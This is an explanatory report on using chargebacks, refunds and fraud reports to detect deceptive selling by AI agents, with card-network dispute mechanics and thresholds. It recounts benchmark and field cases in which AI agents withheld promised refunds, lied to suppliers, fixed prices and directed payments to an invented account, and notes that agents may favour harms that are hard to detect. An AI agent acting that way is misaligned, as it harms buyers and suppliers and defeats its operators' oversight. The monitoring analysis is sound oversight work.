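# Chargebacks, refunds and payment disputes as evidence of fraud by AI agents

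## What are chargebacks, refunds and payment disputes, and who sees them?

A chargeback is the forced reversal of a card payment. It begins with a dispute, in which a cardholder tells the bank that issued the card that something is wrong with a charge. The bank then takes the money back from the seller's side. A refund also returns the buyer's money, but the seller decides to pay it. Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a report sponsored by Mastercard, puts the value of card payments charged back to sellers in 2025 at $34 billion.

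Some sellers are now AI agents, meaning AI systems that act over many steps to earn money by selling goods or services. An agent may write the product listings, set the prices, answer complaints and pay refunds. The person or company that runs it is the operator. An agent can make deceptive sales, which it obtains or keeps through a false statement, a hidden charge, non-delivery or a refund promised and not paid. The agent's own logs may not reveal the deception, but some customers will dispute the charges with their banks, which creates a record outside those logs. A monitor, the person or software that checks the agent's conduct, can use that record, but first has to know who makes it and who can read it.

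### From a $40 sale to a final ruling

Six parties take part in a typical card payment. The buyer has a card from a bank, called the issuer. The seller, or merchant, accepts cards through another bank, called the acquirer, which is responsible to the card network for the merchant. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages and money between the two banks and sets the rules they must follow. A processor, such as Stripe, usually sits between the merchant and the acquirer and handles the merchant's payments day to day. Some companies fill more than one role. American Express, for example, both runs a network and issues cards.

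Suppose an online shop advertises a $40 desk lamp as in stock, with delivery within a week. A buyer enters a Visa card number. The request goes from the processor through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which approves it, and a few days later the merchant receives the $40, less fees. The lamp does not arrive. The buyer writes to the shop, gets a reassuring answer, waits some more, and then disputes the charge in the bank's app.

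Visa's rules for member banks (2024) allow a dispute of this kind only if the cardholder has suffered a financial loss, and they require the issuer to check that the claim is valid. For the lamp, the issuer would file under condition 13.1, goods or services not received. Money then moves immediately. When the merchant uses Stripe, the network debits Stripe, and Stripe debits the merchant for the disputed amount plus a fee (Stripe, *How disputes work*). Visa's guide for merchants explains that the acquirer has to cover the loss if the merchant's account is empty, which gives acquirers a financial reason to care how their merchants behave.

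The merchant can accept the loss or contest it. To contest it, the merchant sends evidence back along the same chain to the issuer, such as a tracking number, a delivery report showing the buyer's address, and copies of the messages between shop and buyer. This is expensive for small sums. Merchants in the Escalent report put the average cost of handling a chargeback at $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs, in total more than three times the price of the lamp. Leaving a dispute unanswered therefore does not amount to admitting fault. An agent that can draft a reply for almost nothing might contest every case, honest or not.

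Most cases end if the issuer rejects the evidence, but Visa's rules provide two further stages. In a dispute about goods or services, the issuer has to make a last attempt to settle, known as pre-arbitration, and may take the case to Visa if the acquirer refuses. If the cardholder denies having authorised the payment, the acquirer has to take both steps instead. Visa can then place the whole loss on one bank or divide it between the two, and the bank it holds responsible also pays the review fee. Some merchants cannot use these stages. TabaPay's *Chargeback Management* lists a case that reaches pre-arbitration as lost, because that processor does not support the stage.

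The issuer and Visa decide who bears the $40, mostly from documents, and neither determines whether the merchant lied. According to Escalent, cardholders win about nine in ten disputes. Because they win so often, a monitor that already knows a buyer opened a dispute, and the reason the buyer gave, can learn little more from the outcome.

### Five records that are easy to confuse

Many people use "dispute" and "chargeback" as synonyms, and Visa's rules use "dispute" for the whole process. But an unhappy buyer can generate five different records, and a monitor who mixes them up will miscount.

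| Record | Who creates it | Who can read it | Does money move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The buyer, by writing to the merchant | The merchant, or whoever runs its inbox | No |
| Refund | The merchant | The merchant, the processor, both banks, the buyer | Yes, by the merchant's choice |
| Pre-dispute inquiry | The issuer | The acquirer, the processor, the merchant | No |
| Fraud report | The issuer | The network, the acquirer, the processor; the merchant if the processor passes it on | No |
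| Chargeback | The issuer, after the buyer's dispute | Both banks, the network, the processor, the merchant | Yes, by force |

Complaints and chargebacks come largely from different people. Escalent found that in three-quarters of disputes, the cardholder went to the issuer without contacting the merchant. When cardholders did contact the merchant, 44% of cases were settled by answering a question and 31% by a refund or replacement, and the remaining quarter went on to a chargeback. Most buyers who dispute a charge are therefore missing from the merchant's inbox, and dispute records leave out everyone the merchant satisfied or discouraged from disputing.

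Refunds are hard to interpret on their own. A payment processor records the same entries for an honest merchant that promptly refunds buyers when parcels go missing and for one that lies to every buyer and refunds the few who protest.

A pre-dispute inquiry is a request from the issuer for information about a charge, often because the cardholder does not recognise it. The merchant can resolve the inquiry by explaining the charge or refunding it in full. If the merchant does not reply, the inquiry can lead to a chargeback that the merchant is likely to lose. Inquiries are a useful early signal, but much of a shop's trade will not produce any. American Express and Discover use them most, and Stripe notes that Visa and Mastercard have dropped them.

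The fraud report causes the most confusion. When a cardholder calls a payment unauthorised, the issuer must notify the network, whether or not it also starts a chargeback. Visa's code for this notice is TC40. *Understanding TC40 Fraud Records*, a help page from the processor Qualpay, describes it as a non-financial alert and shows merchants where to view it. Stripe passes such notices on as "early fraud warnings". A refund does not erase the report unless the merchant reverses the payment almost immediately, usually within two hours of taking it. A merchant can therefore have many fraud reports but few chargebacks.

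Stripe estimates that about 40% of Visa and Mastercard warnings turn into fraud disputes when the merchant does not refund the charge. *Visa TC40 reports and VAMP* (2025), an article in the payments trade magazine The Green Sheet, cites 63.7% from the fraud-prevention company Kount. Neither figure is a safe estimate for a new shop selling $40 lamps, because the two companies serve different merchants and issuers write off many small sums without a chargeback.

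Even the number of chargebacks can differ from the number of bad sales. If a buyer disputes three monthly charges of $50, the issuer sometimes files a single dispute of $150 against one of them. More rarely, one payment leads to two disputes, for instance because the cardholder files again under another reason. Combined disputes matter more here, because an agent that hid a subscription in its checkout page could collect several improper charges for each dispute on its record.

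### What buyers claim, and what it suggests about the seller

The issuer attaches a reason code to each dispute. Each network has its own list of codes, and Stripe's *Dispute reason code categories* sorts them into groups. A buyer may claim that the payment was unauthorised, that the goods never arrived, that they were defective or didn't match the description, that the merchant kept charging for a cancelled subscription, or that the merchant owes a refund. Other codes cover processing errors, such as a duplicate charge or a wrong amount.

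Claims about delivery, description, cancellation and refunds all concern something the merchant did or failed to do, and they correspond fairly closely to the ways a seller can deceive a buyer. None of them proves deception, because a courier can lose a parcel, and Visa's "not as described" condition also covers damage in transit and disagreements about quality. A processing error more often results from faulty software or carelessness, although an agent that regularly charged more than the agreed price would also cause disputes in this category. An unauthorised payment is, in principle, made by a thief using someone else's card details, in which case the merchant is also a victim.

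That last distinction is not reliable in practice. Visa lists an unclear merchant name on the bank statement as a common cause of "unauthorised" disputes over online payments. A buyer who signed up for a free trial and later finds a $40 charge from an unfamiliar company may sincerely tell the bank that nobody authorised it, and the hidden charge is then recorded as card theft.

Fraud reports have their own type codes, and two codes on Visa's list, as reproduced by the acquirer Valitor, directly concern the seller. Code C, "merchant misrepresentation", covers a merchant that sells substandard items or charges more, or for longer, than the buyer expected. Code D covers a merchant that manipulates the account holder into making a payment. A monitor can use the codes to pick out these reports, provided that the issuer chose the right code. Discarding every fraud report as a stolen-card case would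 lose them.

The names of the reason codes can also mislead. Visa's condition 13.5, "misrepresentation", applies only to a short list of businesses and practices, including timeshare resale, debt relief, technical support, schemes that promise an income, and trial offers whose further charges the merchant did not make clear. An agent's false description of a product would usually belong under 13.3, "not as described", which also covers broken and disappointing goods. Mastercard's categories are broader. Its code 4853 covers goods not provided, defective goods, counterfeits, unprocessed refunds and disputed subscriptions, and Stripe files all of these under "product unacceptable". A monitor cannot tell from that label alone which promise the merchant broke, but may be able to tell from the cardholder's statement to the bank, which Stripe makes available to the merchant.

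The mix of reasons also depends on the type of business. More than 90% of TabaPay's chargebacks concern fraud. Consumers in the Escalent report most often cited delivery problems, including wrong items, as their reason for disputing a charge, followed closely by fraud and unrecognised charges. This difference is unsurprising because TabaPay's chargebacks often arise from payments that fund an account, which involve no delivery. A shop's dispute reasons are therefore most informative when compared with those of shops that sell similar things.

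### Where the agent stands

If an agent runs the lamp shop, the operator is still legally the merchant. The account is in the operator's name, and the $40 comes out of the operator's balance. But the agent wrote "in stock", sent the reassuring answer, and may well draft the reply to the bank. The payment record may look the same as it would for a shop with human staff.

Dispute notices reach the merchant through the processor's website, by email, and as automatic messages to the merchant's software. If the operator rarely checks on the business, the agent may be the only one reading any of them. A monitor that relies on the agent's weekly summary will then learn of the lamp dispute only if the agent chooses to mention it, even though the evidence originated outside the agent's control.

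Direct access to the processor's data removes that weakness, and the tools for it exist. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes separate keys, or access credentials, for AI applications that need their own lasting access to a Stripe account. Stripe's *API permissions reference* describes restricted keys that allow only chosen kinds of data and actions. An operator could give the agent one key for its daily work and give the monitor another that only allows it to read disputes, refunds and fraud warnings. Stripe also signs its automatic messages, so the recipient can verify where they came from, which isn't possible with a summary typed by the agent.

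Refunds need particular care because the agent may be issuing them. PayPal offers a toolkit that lets AI agents process refunds and look up their details. The processor still logs each refund, and a monitor with its own access can see the amount and date. The log will not contain the conversation that led to the refund, or any record of buyers the agent refused to refund.

How much a monitor can see depends on whom it works for. A processor can compare disputes across many merchants, but it does not see the agent's instructions or know whether the goods were ever in stock. A card network sees payments that the same operator runs through several processors, but with less detail about each sale. The developer of the underlying AI model may hold some of the agent's conversations, but it has no role in the card system and receives payment data only if the operator shares them. The operator is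 best placed to compare the conversations with the payment data, but it also profits from the sales.

### Lagging and leading evidence

Disputes are lagging evidence, which means they appear only after the harm has happened. By the time a buyer disputes a payment, they have paid, waited and given up. Cardholders typically have 120 days from the payment to file. Leading evidence is available before or during the harm. In the lamp shop, it might be a stock file showing zero lamps when the agent wrote "in stock", or the lack of any order to a supplier after the buyer paid.

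Fraud reports, which Stripe calls "early fraud warnings", also lag. The issuer usually files one after hearing from the cardholder, and Stripe warns that it can arrive later than the dispute itself. According to The Green Sheet, this lag makes an acquirer's new merchant accounts look healthy at first, then deteriorate as the fraud reports arrive.

Disputes arrive late, but they are still useful if they can contradict the agent's logs. The logs mostly record what the agent wrote and did, and an agent that deceives customers may also use them to mislead its operator. They can also be wrong without the agent lying, for example if a supplier falsely confirmed that it had shipped the lamp. The buyer knows whether the lamp arrived and could lose $40 by not reporting that it didn't. The issuer records the claim in a system that the agent cannot edit. A monitor can trust both sources somewhat more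 when they agree, and it can investigate specific orders when buyers repeatedly file "not received" disputes for orders that the agent logged as delivered.

The record is only partly independent, because the merchant's side supplies the evidence against the claim. In April 2023 the FTC (the US consumer protection agency) and the state of Florida sued Chargebacks911, a company that contests chargebacks for merchants. They alleged that it had sent card companies misleading material, including screenshots of websites other than those the buyers had visited. The company and its owners later agreed to a settlement that bars them from knowingly using deceptive information on clients' behalf. An agent with access to the shop's files could assemble a similar false reply, and the issuer might accept it. Visa advises merchants to track both the disputes they receive and those that remain after their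 replies. The first count is safer for a monitor, because it includes disputes that customers thought worth opening but the agent won.

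## Would deceptive sales by an AI agent show up as disputes?

Most public evidence on how selling agents treat customers comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which an AI model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Several models cheated or stonewalled simulated buyers who wanted their money back, but those buyers had no bank through which to dispute the charge. With real buyers, deception would show up in payment records only if they noticed it, decided to act, and had paid in a way that allows a dispute.

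### What the models did to customers

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. How much the simulated customers buy depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds. The main score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

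The prompt gives the model a strong reason to keep every dollar. Andon tells it that only its final bank balance will count. The website Claude World quotes a blunter line, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", and calls it the single instruction. The published prompt is longer, but much of the rest is practical detail about addresses, fees and payment methods.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, provided the clearest case of a deceptive sale. A customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. According to Claude World, the model promised her a $3.50 refund and never sent it, reasoning that "every dollar counts", and later listed "Refund Avoidance" as a saving. It finished with an average of $8,018, a record at the time. Unpaid refunds can explain very little of that total, since a hundred of them at $3.50 each would come to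 about 4% of it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists lying about refunds among the practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Andon found no such deception by Opus 4.8, though it still fixed prices with competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Andon's co-founder Petersson (2026) said that the payment was a refund for a defective item and that Fable considered withholding it. This is weaker evidence than Bonnie's missing $3.50, because a model that considers withholding a refund may still pay it.

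Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says the model ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Its average balance was $11,182. The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused customer refunds, and xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

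In real payment data, a false promise would probably keep more sales from showing up as disputes than an open refusal would. A buyer whose request the shop refuses can go to the bank the same day. A buyer with a written promise has a better claim but also a reason to wait, and some who wait will forget about $3.50.

A model could also score highly without cheating customers. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, averaged $15,515, more than any of the models above, and Andon reports that it never lied. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Andon attributes much of the drop in earnings to incompetence. For example, the model often left its machine mostly empty, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent's profits to judge whether it is cheating customers.

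### How far the simulation can be trusted

These results show that an agent with a simple profit goal can start deceiving customers without anyone asking it to. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents would do so in a real shop.

One reason is the prompt, because an agent told to "do whatever it takes" may take it literally, and few shop owners would give a new employee only that instruction. But real operators do tell agents to make money, and many will not think to add an instruction about refunds.

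The models also often knew or suspected that nobody could be hurt, which Fable 5 used as a justification. Opus 4.8 considered whether price fixing might get it reported, and Andon concluded that this model turned down unethical actions mainly to avoid the consequences. An agent like that might behave better in a real shop, where there are consequences, or it might only become more careful about where it cheats.

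The number of runs is also small. Andon ran each of the September models six times alone and set them against each other in four Arena games. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. For refunds, Andon mostly gives quoted examples and general descriptions such as "most", which cannot be used to calculate a rate of deceptive sales.

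Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This strict definition is fair, because models often recall prices incorrectly. But a real buyer cannot see the model's reasoning and will dispute an honest mistake as readily as a lie.

The biggest gap here is that Vending-Bench appears to have no chargebacks, so a model that ignores Bonnie keeps $3.50 and runs no further risk. Customers can pay by cash or card, and card payments arrive in the model's account within a day. Andon's description includes refund demands but doesn't mention banks taking money back.

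In a real shop, refusing a refund would risk a chargeback and the processor's fee. Suppose the fee is $15 and the shop loses every dispute. Refusing a $3.50 refund then costs $18.50 if the buyer disputes the charge and nothing if the buyer gives up. On average, refusing costs less than refunding as long as fewer than 19% of refused buyers go to their bank. A fee of this size would deter a calculating agent only if disputes over small sums were fairly common.

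### Real businesses run by agents

Agents have been selling to real people since at least 2025. In an early experiment by Anthropic, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Customers paid through Venmo, a US payment app, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) later counted seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could write to them on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

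In 2026 Andon moved on to premises open to the public. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Mona the lease, the budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm. Another agent runs a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent directs each business, while agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. This division of labour creates a new way for refunds to fail, because the agent that answers the buyer may sincerely promise $40 that the agent in charge of the money never pays. The buyer would have the same grounds for a dispute as if the first agent had lied.

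Most of the known failures of these businesses cost the operator money and didn't harm customers. Google's Gemini, which first ran the café, once agreed to a 99% discount, and Petersson linked this kind of behaviour to Andon's decision to replace it with a GPT model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an earlier vending machine into giving away its entire stock. These cases don't show that real agents won't cheat customers, because reporters and pranksters ask for free things and so find agents that give things away. A customer who believed a false product description wouldn't know there was anything to report.

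No one appears to have published a dispute record for a seller run by an AI agent. The existing businesses would produce few disputes anyway, because a customer at the café counter can see the coffee before leaving and an office worker with a stale snack can complain on Slack. The closest match to the online lamp shop is a set of websites in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI models think up real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses on display, including a seller of funeral programmes and a translation service, had made 11 sales in total. Even if one sale in fifty led to a dispute, there would be an 80% chance that 11 sales produced none.

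Petersson has proposed a way to get more evidence from so few businesses. His team copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's full history, and continues it as a simulation that they can repeat many times. They tested this on a radio station run by an agent, replaying a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches. Over 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Petersson reports that the agents showed much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The same method could give an agent the same refund request 25 times and count how often it pays the refund it promises. This would measure the agent's conduct, but evidence of how buyers respond would still have to come from real payment data or surveys.

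### From a deceptive sale to a dispute

A simple formula connects what the agent does with what the bank sees:

d = b + s × q × r × c

Here d is the share of all sales that end in a dispute. The other letters stand for:

- b, the ordinary dispute rate, which the shop would have even if the agent were honest
- s, the share of sales that are deceptive
- q, the chance that a deceived buyer notices
- r, the chance that a buyer who notices wants to dispute the charge and tries to
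- c, the share of those sales in which the buyer has a right to dispute, which depends mainly on how they paid

Suppose b is 0.5%, s is 20%, q is 50%, r is 10% and c is 90%. These values are invented to show how the steps combine. Out of 1,000 sales, 200 are deceptive. Half of those buyers notice, which leaves 100. Ten of the 100 try to dispute the charge, and nine of those ten paid in a way that lets them. Adding the five ordinary disputes gives 14, so d is 1.4%.

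This agent deceives one customer in five, yet its dispute rate stays just under Visa's 1.5% limit for merchants. Only nine of the 200 deceived buyers file a dispute. The other five of the 14 disputes have nothing to do with deception.

The formula adds the two sources of disputes as if no sale could belong to both, which makes almost no difference when the rates are this low. It also counts all sales, including those paid for in cash, whereas a processor's dispute rate covers only the payments it handles. A monitor therefore has to check which sales a reported rate covers before comparing it with d.

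A monitor cannot work out s from the dispute rate alone. An excess of 0.9 percentage points over the ordinary rate could come from an agent that deceives 20% of buyers, 4.5% of whom end up in the record, or from one that deceives 2% of buyers, 45% of whom do. If b is known, the excess gives a minimum but puts almost no limit on the maximum. At least 0.9% of sales must have gone wrong in some way beyond the ordinary, since each deceptive sale normally leads to no more than one dispute.

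The kind of deception matters a lot because it changes both q and r. In the table below, the agent again deceives 20% of buyers, b is 0.5% and c is 90%. The values for q and r are guesses meant only to show the range.

| What the agent does | Buyers who notice (q) | Noticing buyers who dispute (r) | Disputes per 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells lamps that never arrive | 95% | 40% | 73 |
| Hides a monthly charge | 50% | 30% | 32 |
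| Promises a $3.50 refund and keeps it | 80% | 2% | 8 |
| Falsely calls a cotton shirt organic | 5% | 10% | 6 |
| Nothing deceptive | – | – | 5 |

An agent that takes money for lamps it never ships would have an unusual number of disputes within a few hundred sales. An agent that falsely sells shirts as organic deceives just as many people but adds only about one dispute per thousand sales, which no monitor could distinguish from ordinary variation in a small shop.

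An agent may also mix methods, and the most visible one will then dominate the dispute record. With the values in the table, an agent that fails to ship 2% of orders and misdescribes the product in another 18% would have about 13 disputes per 1,000 sales. Nearly nine in ten of the disputes beyond an honest shop's usual number would concern the missing orders. If the operator fixed the shipping, the dispute rate would fall to about 6 per 1,000, close to an honest shop's, even though 18% of sales would still be deceptive.

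### How many victims speak up

The values of q and r are hard to find for real buyers. People can't report a deception they never noticed, so a survey of victims provides no information about q and at best some about r.

The best-known US figures come from consumer fraud surveys by the FTC. Keith Anderson, an economist who worked on the surveys, found in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) that 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles complaints about companies). This rate is low even though everyone in the sample knew enough about the fraud to describe it to an interviewer.

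The 4.8% figure would be the wrong value for r in the formula, because people probably dispute charges more often than they complain to officials. A complaint to a government body takes effort and seldom brings the money back, while a dispute can take a few taps in a banking app and usually succeeds. Still, the survey shows that most victims don't use official channels, and it gives no reason to expect that nearly everyone who notices a deception will act.

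Escalent's finding that three-quarters of disputes begin without any contact with the merchant is not enough to estimate r either, because it leaves out people who noticed something wrong and did nothing. A researcher would need to start with buyers known to have been deceived and follow them.

Enforcement cases are one possible sample. If a court finds that a seller hid the same subscription from all its customers, and the seller's processor has a record of every dispute, a monitor could divide the extra disputes by the number of customers to get q × r × c for that scheme, without needing the three values separately. The result would apply best to similar schemes with similar prices. It could be too high for sellers in general, because regulators tend to notice the companies that people complain about.

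### What leaves little or no trace

Some deceptions leave the buyer satisfied with the purchase. An agent that falsely says "only two left" may hurry someone into buying a lamp that then arrives on time and works. Invented reviews and false claims about where or how something was made have the same effect. The buyer might have paid less or bought elsewhere if they had known the truth, but they never find out, so they have no reason to dispute the charge.

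Small losses often don't lead to chargebacks, even when the customer notices them. Bonnie knew that her refund had not come, but few people would spend ten minutes on the phone to recover $3.50. If she did call, the bank might write off the sum, leaving no chargeback on the shop's record. The same trick used on 10,000 customers would bring in $35,000. A monitor can find such losses more easily by checking promised refunds against actual payments than by waiting for disputes.

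Some payment methods, such as cash, don't allow chargebacks. Cash is one of the two ways to pay in Vending-Bench. A buyer who pays cash can complain to the shop, write a bad review or go to court, but has no card issuer to reverse the payment.

US rules on electronic payments protect people against bank transfers they did not authorise and against errors by the bank. They usually don't cover a transfer that a buyer made willingly after a seller lied, even though the buyer may expect the bank to help. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer since October 2024, up to £85,000. However, the British rules exclude ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, such as goods that never arrive or are faulty. A purchase from a registered shop run by a dishonest agent could count as either fraud or an ordinary dispute.

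Some payments from a bank account can be reversed. Under the European SEPA direct debit scheme, in which the seller collects the money with the buyer's permission, a consumer can reclaim a payment within eight weeks without giving a reason. The effect is similar to a chargeback, and the seller's bank has a record of the returned payment, but that record is less useful to a monitor because it may not show what went wrong.

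Protection varies between payment apps and sometimes between payments on the same app. Venmo, for instance, offers purchase protection only on payments that qualify as purchases, which excludes ordinary payments between friends. When an app does accept claims, it handles them itself, so they may never reach a card network. A complaint may also fail to identify the seller. Any customer who sent money to the invented account in Anthropic's office shop would have paid a stranger or no one, and a complaint to Venmo would not have pointed to the shop.

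Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, come closest to cash. The sender cannot reverse a transfer once it is recorded on the blockchain, a shared ledger. The company that issues the token may be able to freeze an account, for instance on a court's order, but it does not settle disputes over whether a purchase arrived. Stablecoins suit software that pays for things automatically, and the crypto company Coinbase's x402 payment system uses them for this purpose. If agents come to sell mainly to other agents through such systems, buyers in many deceptive sales could have no right to a chargeback.

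A monitor can easily mistake a lack of disputes among cash or stablecoin sales for a sign of satisfied customers, when these payment methods give customers no way to file a dispute. Petersson told his audience about a similar error by the café's GPT agent. The agent concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because it saw no past sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time. The monitor has to leave cash and stablecoin sales out of the dispute rate and judge them by other means, such as complaints and delivery records.

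### Harm to suppliers and rivals

Much of the misconduct in Vending-Bench did not involve customers. Slides from Petersson's talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), list seven kinds of conduct under the headings of collusion, deception and power seeking. Only lying about refunds directly concerns a customer, and the other six affect suppliers and competitors.

The agents told many of their lies to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for.

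A supplier in this position cannot use a chargeback, because it is the one receiving the money. It may notice a missing payment or a duplicate delivery in its own accounts, but it has little chance of discovering that a rival's quote was invented. If an agent bought stock by card and then falsely told its bank that the goods had not arrived, the dispute would appear on the supplier's record, even though the supplier was the victim.

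Price fixing harms customers, but it also leaves no disputes. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of an Arena game in which the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could report problems to "management", which acknowledged each message but never intervened.

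Anyone who bought a bottle at the price the sellers had secretly agreed on was charged the amount on the label and got the drink. They may have paid too much, but no reason code covers price-fixing when the charge is correct and the goods are as described. The buyer would also have no way of knowing about the agreement. The evidence of it is in the agents' emails to each other. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its Arena games.

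Fable 5's conduct suggests that agents may even favour harms that are unlikely to lead to disputes. It lied to suppliers and started cartels, but refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon tentatively suggests that the model's limits may depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If the explanation is right, an agent would be most willing to deceive where buyers do not notice or cannot dispute, and its dispute rate would be lowest in those parts of its business.

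## What do card networks' dispute thresholds measure, and whom do they catch?

Visa and Mastercard check merchants' disputes every month and charge fees when the numbers get too high. A shop run by an AI agent faces the same checks as any other. But the networks count disputes regardless of who was at fault, and their main limits don't reach most small shops, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that the agent is honest.

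### How Visa calculates its ratio

Visa's scheme is the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, or VAMP. In 2025 it replaced separate programmes for fraud and disputes with one monthly figure, the VAMP ratio. Visa's fact sheet gives the formula:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

The formula uses counts, so a dispute over a $3.50 snack weighs as much as one over a $900 sofa. It covers only card-not-present payments, such as online orders, in which the merchant never handles the card, so card payments at the counter of Andon's Stockholm café would not enter the ratio.

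Visa counts a payment twice if it leads to both a fraud report and a dispute, as Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* explains. Suppose the lamp shop makes 1,000 Visa sales in a month. Six buyers dispute a charge as unauthorised, which also produces six fraud reports, and four dispute a charge because their lamp never came. Only 1% of the sales are disputed, but the fraud reports bring the total to 16 and the ratio to 1.6%.

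Double counting gives some deceptions more weight than others. If a buyer discovers a hidden monthly charge, they may call it unauthorised and their complaint would then count twice, whereas a complaint about a lamp that never arrived will usually count once.

Visa does not count disputes that the merchant settles through a pre-dispute service, typically by refunding the buyer before a chargeback happens. It also does not count fraud reports that qualify for Compelling Evidence 3.0, a procedure in which the merchant shows that the same customer made earlier purchases without disputing them. Both exclusions depend on when Visa draws the data, so a dispute settled late may still count. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, from the processor Checkout.com, if a merchant settles an "unauthorised" claim through Rapid Dispute Resolution, Visa's automatic refund service,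 the dispute is not counted but the fraud report still is.

An ordinary refund may persuade a buyer not to open a dispute, but neither a refund nor a win for the merchant removes an existing dispute from Visa's count. Visa also counts some disputes that Stripe leaves out of the merchant's account data because the merchant owes nothing on them, such as disputes over charges already refunded. A monitor that uses only the merchant's own list of disputes can therefore calculate a lower ratio than Visa's, especially if the agent issues many refunds. Stripe's VAMP dashboard includes Visa's official figures, but they arrive a month late.

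According to Stripe, Visa assigns each fraud report or dispute to the month in which it arrives and divides the total by that month's sales. According to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*, Visa divides by the previous month's sales. The two companies may be describing the same calculation, since Visa works out each month's ratio in the following month. Either way, disputes over March sales may be divided by May sales, which lowers a growing shop's ratio.

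### How large a seller must be

Visa initially set the merchant limit at 2.2% in most regions. On 1 April 2026 it lowered the limit to 1.5% in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific. Latin America and the Caribbean already had a limit of 1.5%.

Sources disagree about where the old 2.2% limit still applies. Checkout.com's *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud* lists only the Middle East and North Africa as exempt from the reduction. Visa's fact sheet exempts Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Stripe gives the same wider region, as does Shopify's merchant guide, *Fraud and dispute monitoring programs*. Under Visa's fact sheet, the limit for a merchant in Kenya is therefore still 2.2%.

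A merchant exceeds the limit only if it has both a high ratio and at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. In Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the minimum is 150, with a combined value of at least $75,000.

A seller that just meets both the 1.5% ratio and the minimum count of 1,500 fraud reports and disputes has 100,000 sales a month. A seller with 20,000 sales and 1,000 fraud reports and disputes has a ratio of 5%, more than three times the limit, but is still 500 short of the minimum count. It would need a ratio of 7.5% before the merchant limit applied.

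Visa also calculates the ratio separately for each account. According to Stripe, Visa identifies an account by its acquirer and the fixed part of the name on the buyer's bank statement. An operator whose agent sells under five different names may therefore have five ratios, each with its own minimum count.

Mastercard's minimum is much lower. Its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) describes the current scheme, the Excessive Chargeback Program. Mastercard divides the number of chargebacks an acquirer receives for a merchant in one month by the number of Mastercard transactions the merchant had in the previous month. It does not add fraud reports, so an unauthorised payment counts once if the issuer charges it back and not at all if the issuer writes off the loss.

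According to TabaPay, a merchant enters Mastercard's programme when it has at least 100 chargebacks in a month and a chargeback ratio of at least 1.5%. A higher tier starts at 300 chargebacks and 3%. A merchant with 100 chargebacks meets the 1.5% ratio only if it has about 6,700 sales or fewer. Mastercard has another programme for fraud chargebacks alone, but it requires about $50,000 of them in a month, which is about 1,250 chargebacks for a merchant selling $40 lamps.

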